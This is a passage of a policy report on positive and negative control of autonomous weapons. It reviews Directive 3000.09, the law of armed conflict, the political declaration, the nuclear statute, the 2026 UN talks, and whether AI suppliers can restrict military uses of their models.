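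She can also set the rule separately for each area. She might judge the harm of an unwanted attack to be five times the value of a valid one in open country, and a hundred times near the town. With *q* at 0.05, the threshold of 19*B* lies between the two. If the law permits it, she could use a recall rule in open country and a release rule near the town. This would keep many of the attacks that would be lost if a release rule covered the whole square, without exposing the town to munitions that nobody can call off.

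## Which laws and policies already require positive or negative control?

No published law or policy specifies whether the commander of the radar mission should use a release rule or a recall rule. Existing rules still limit her choice because they include versions of three demands: forces must carry out orders, they must prevent unauthorised use, and people must give a machine only tasks they are entitled to assign. The main texts are the American directive on autonomous weapons, the law of armed conflict, a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, and an American statute on AI in nuclear command. Few of them use the terms positive and negative control, so the table's matching of clauses to demands is an interpretation.

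| Text | Forces carry out orders | Forces prevent unauthorised use | People delegate only with authority | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Operators can activate and deactivate functions | Designers guard against tampering and interference | Senior officials approve most new types of autonomous weapon | Binds American forces, but the Pentagon can change it |
| Law of armed conflict | Attackers cancel or suspend attacks that prove unlawful | Commanders prevent and suppress breaches of the law | States review new weapons, which covers delegation only indirectly | Binds states |
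| Political declaration | States can deactivate systems that misbehave | States adopt safeguards against failures | Use stays within a human chain of command | Not binding |
| Nuclear statute | AI does not compromise the checking of orders | The same | People act to carry out the president's decisions | A statement of national policy |

### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The most detailed rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), and they would cover the radar mission. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not if the operator selects only a model of tank. "Mobile radars" is also too general, so the twelve munitions are autonomous weapons.

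The requirement that a weapon stop or consult an operator when it cannot keep to the intended time and area serves both positive and negative control. Testing and training must give "sufficient confidence" that it will do so. A munition still searching at 04:00 with a dead radio can only stop, so at the limits of the order the requirement works like a release rule. Inside the square and before 04:00, it lets the munition attack without radio contact. The 2012 directive's separate rule on lost communications has no direct counterpart in the 2023 text, so designers and commanders have more room to choose a recall rule.

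The directive gives orders to stop only limited protection. It requires clear procedures for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions, and the Pentagon's AI principles, which it incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither provision requires a working link throughout the flight. The principle on unintended behaviour also would not cover a ceasefire at 03:30, because the munitions would be doing what the commander had told them to do. The directive defines a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, but it does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to that class.

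The directive requires stronger safeguards against unauthorised parties where interference or an unintended engagement could cause more harm, so a munition with a large warhead should have better protection against tampering than one with a small warhead. Under the glossary, designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level, but the weapon must still be able to carry out its mission, so they are not expected to eliminate the risk by making it hold fire. This is close to the always/never dilemma. An army could meet the glossary's standard with either a release rule or a recall rule, depending on what its officials found acceptable.

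The senior review concerns delegation. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before forces field them. The officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures put it outside the earlier approval. Commanders must then use each weapon consistently with its testing and approval. If the officials had approved the munitions only for open desert, sending them to find and attack targets on their own near a town would be unauthorised delegation, even if headquarters had agreed to it.

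The review approves a type of weapon and its intended use, not each mission, and it has large exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. A system like Patriot would probably be exempt when protecting a base, although its shootdowns in 2003 are among the best-documented failures of delegation to a weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the rules on time, area and tampering.

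### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The latest update as of March 2026 dated from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new update and required a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce argument in Washington over whether the existing safeguards are adequate.

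The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version as of December 2026, though it may have been changed or replaced without public notice. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, and some of the rules that commanders follow may never be public.

Another American document, a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, has already moved towards more delegation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes how the doctrine contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". If attacks go ahead unless the monitor objects, this is a shift from a release rule to a recall rule. The doctrine also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is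 always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's account and the doctrine can both be true, because the official was describing current systems and the doctrine's passage concerns future ones.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should cover the software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Suppose a program on a server finds the radars and sends each munition the coordinates of one. The munition only flies to those coordinates, and the server does not look like a weapon. The gap may be narrower than CSIS suggests, because under the existing test a munition is semi-autonomous only if an operator selected its target, wherever the software runs. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and officials might accept that the server is not one. An explicit rule would remove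 this doubt and make it harder to change the server's software without a new review.

### Legal review and the duty to cancel

The law of armed conflict binds states whether or not their policies mention autonomy. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, including when the military services modify them.

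This review tests the weapon rather than anyone's authority, so it supports the framework only indirectly. To judge whether people could use a munition lawfully, a lawyer needs to know how reliably it attacks only the targets they choose. For learned software, the lawyer needs test results from the places where the army intends to use it. A weapon that nobody can call off could still pass review if people can use it lawfully within narrow limits.

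American legal reviews of counter-drone weapons are about to become faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the Secretary of War signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 under which these reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. Commanders are also to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Ten days may be enough for a familiar kind of jammer. For a new interceptor with machine-learning software, the information requirement is the safeguard, because a lawyer can insist on seeing adequate tests before the 10 days begin.

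The duty to cancel an attack is the law's nearest equivalent to positive control over an order to stop. Article 57 of the same Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The customary rule, which also binds states outside the Protocol, requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel such an attack. The duty is narrower than positive control because it would apply if a school bus were beside the radar, but not if a commander changed her mind for tactical reasons.

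Two words in the rule are hard to apply to autonomous weapons. "Feasible" seems to excuse a commander who has no link to the munition, just as it excuses a gunner whose shell is already in the air. But Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. If the commander could have used a munition with a dependable abort function, with little harm to the mission, then choosing one without it is hard to defend. "Apparent" is harder to apply, because nothing becomes apparent to a person who isn't watching. Read narrowly, the rule would require least of a commander who had arranged to see nothing after launch, which is a good reason for the ICRC to want supervision as a separate requirement.

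Older rules on mines are more precise about weapons that users cannot recall. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in a thousand to still work after 120 days. These are binding requirements of negative control, with a measurable standard that Directive 3000.09 lacks. They do not cover loitering munitions, but they show that states can agree on such limits.

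### The political declaration and the nuclear statute

More than fifty states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It calls for military AI to be accountable, including by being used within "a responsible human chain of command and control". It also recommends safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

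The phrase about the chain of command is probably the clearest international statement that delegation should be authorised. If one munition assigns a target to another, someone in the chain should have permitted this and should answer for the result. But the declaration does not specify which decisions a person must make, or whether that person must be able to reach the weapon, so a state could endorse it and use either a release rule or a recall rule. The declaration is also not legally binding, and a state that ignored it would face embarrassment at most.

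The February 2023 version of the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy called for human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The version that states endorsed from that November omitted the passage. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It specifically covers the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions.

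This comes closer to the framework than any of the other texts. Crews validate communications to establish that an instruction is authoritative, so a fault in that step could make them reject a genuine order or accept a forged one. "Positive" means what it meant for the bombers of 1958, that nothing happens without a definite act, and the principle amounts to a release rule. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decision but does not prevent AI from shaping the warning and advice behind that decision. The section is a statement of policy, so it also creates no penalty or inspection.

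In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States was therefore willing to use the word "control" for nuclear weapons while resisting it for autonomous ones. The difference is understandable, because an air-defence battery often cannot wait for a person at every step, as a nuclear force can in most circumstances.

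### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 the Convention's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Before the Review Conference of November 2026, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

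The group's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", might require a live link for a munition that searches for two hours but only limits set in advance for a missile interceptor. The United States objects to fixing one form of human control for all weapons, and "context-appropriate" gives it some of the flexibility it wants. The drawback is that two armies could follow the same text, one with a release rule and the other with a recall rule, and each could call its choice appropriate to the context.

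The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding text was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

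About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties could block negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

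Supporters have far more votes in the UN General Assembly. In October, 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. At least 35 of them must be outside the convention, since it has only 128 parties. Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind the states that stayed out, including some whose armies are among the most likely to use the weapons.

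The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots takes much the same position. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from both kinds of control, because a commander cannot count on such a weapon to carry out her order or to stay within it. The ban on targeting people follows from neither, because campaigners would still object to a weapon that attacked exactly the soldiers its commander had authorised it to attack and stopped whenever she ordered it to.

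The other military powers hold a range of positions. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, lists Ukraine among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukraine is fighting a war in which autonomy is a growing advantage. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025. It also says that British military policy requires "appropriate human oversight" and that NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and clear human responsibility.

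China has supported a ban in principle but defined the weapons it would cover very narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it listed the features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon, including that nobody can terminate its operation once it has started. Under that definition, adding an abort function might exempt a weapon from the ban, even if jamming would usually block the abort signal.

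Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons and prohibits indiscriminate attacks by any means. But it does not clearly require that an autonomous weapon remain able to receive an order to stop, or specify which decisions a commander may delegate to a machine. Opponents of a treaty often argue that existing law is enough, but the case for new rules on these two points is strong, whether or not they take the form of a treaty.

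### Can a supplier exercise negative control?

Companies can also restrict what armies do with their products. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, an American AI company, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive actions. By about the start of October, a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

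A supplier's restriction can block a use that the whole chain of command has approved, so it is generally an outside check on command rather than negative control. For example, the supplier of a commercial model used in the radar munitions might forbid fully autonomous attacks. The effect of such a restriction on control depends on how it works.

If the supplier's restriction is only a term in the contract, the commander still has the authority to order the attack. Her crew may put the government in breach of contract by obeying, but they do not use a weapon without authority. If headquarters copies the term into its own orders, she has no authority to give the munitions the restricted task. The restriction then works as a rule on delegation, or as negative control if her authority to attack depends on it.

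If a technical restriction prevents the model from selecting targets, an authorised order fails, and so does positive control. A remote shutdown by the supplier would be worse, because the munitions might lose the software they need to attack or to interpret an order to stop. Pakistan refused American coded locks for its nuclear weapons out of a similar fear.

The June memorandum addresses this danger by requiring agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on modification also serves negative control, since a hidden change could make a weapon attack something nobody had authorised. As far as the law permits, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although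 they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

The government's case is strongest against remote switches and hidden refusals, because a commander should know before a mission what her weapons will do, and a company's executives do not answer to voters for the country's defence. CSIS wants the government to own the software that directs its drones, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". But the government could own the software and still not know where a model is unreliable, which the developer may understand better. A restriction that the supplier discloses before the sale is much easier to defend. It is like a manufacturer's warning that a munition does not work in fog, and the government can test the claim or buy from someone else.

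"Any lawful use" also permits more than it may seem to, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons outright and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Without a supplier's limit, much of the remaining restraint is what the department imposes on itself, and Arms Control Today interprets the order on vendors as implying that the department would reassess earlier restraints. Congress could set a firmer limit by passing a statute that reserves certain decisions for people. An order to hand those decisions to a machine would then lack lawful authority from the start. The Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons is a step in that direction, but the committee's vote did not make them law.
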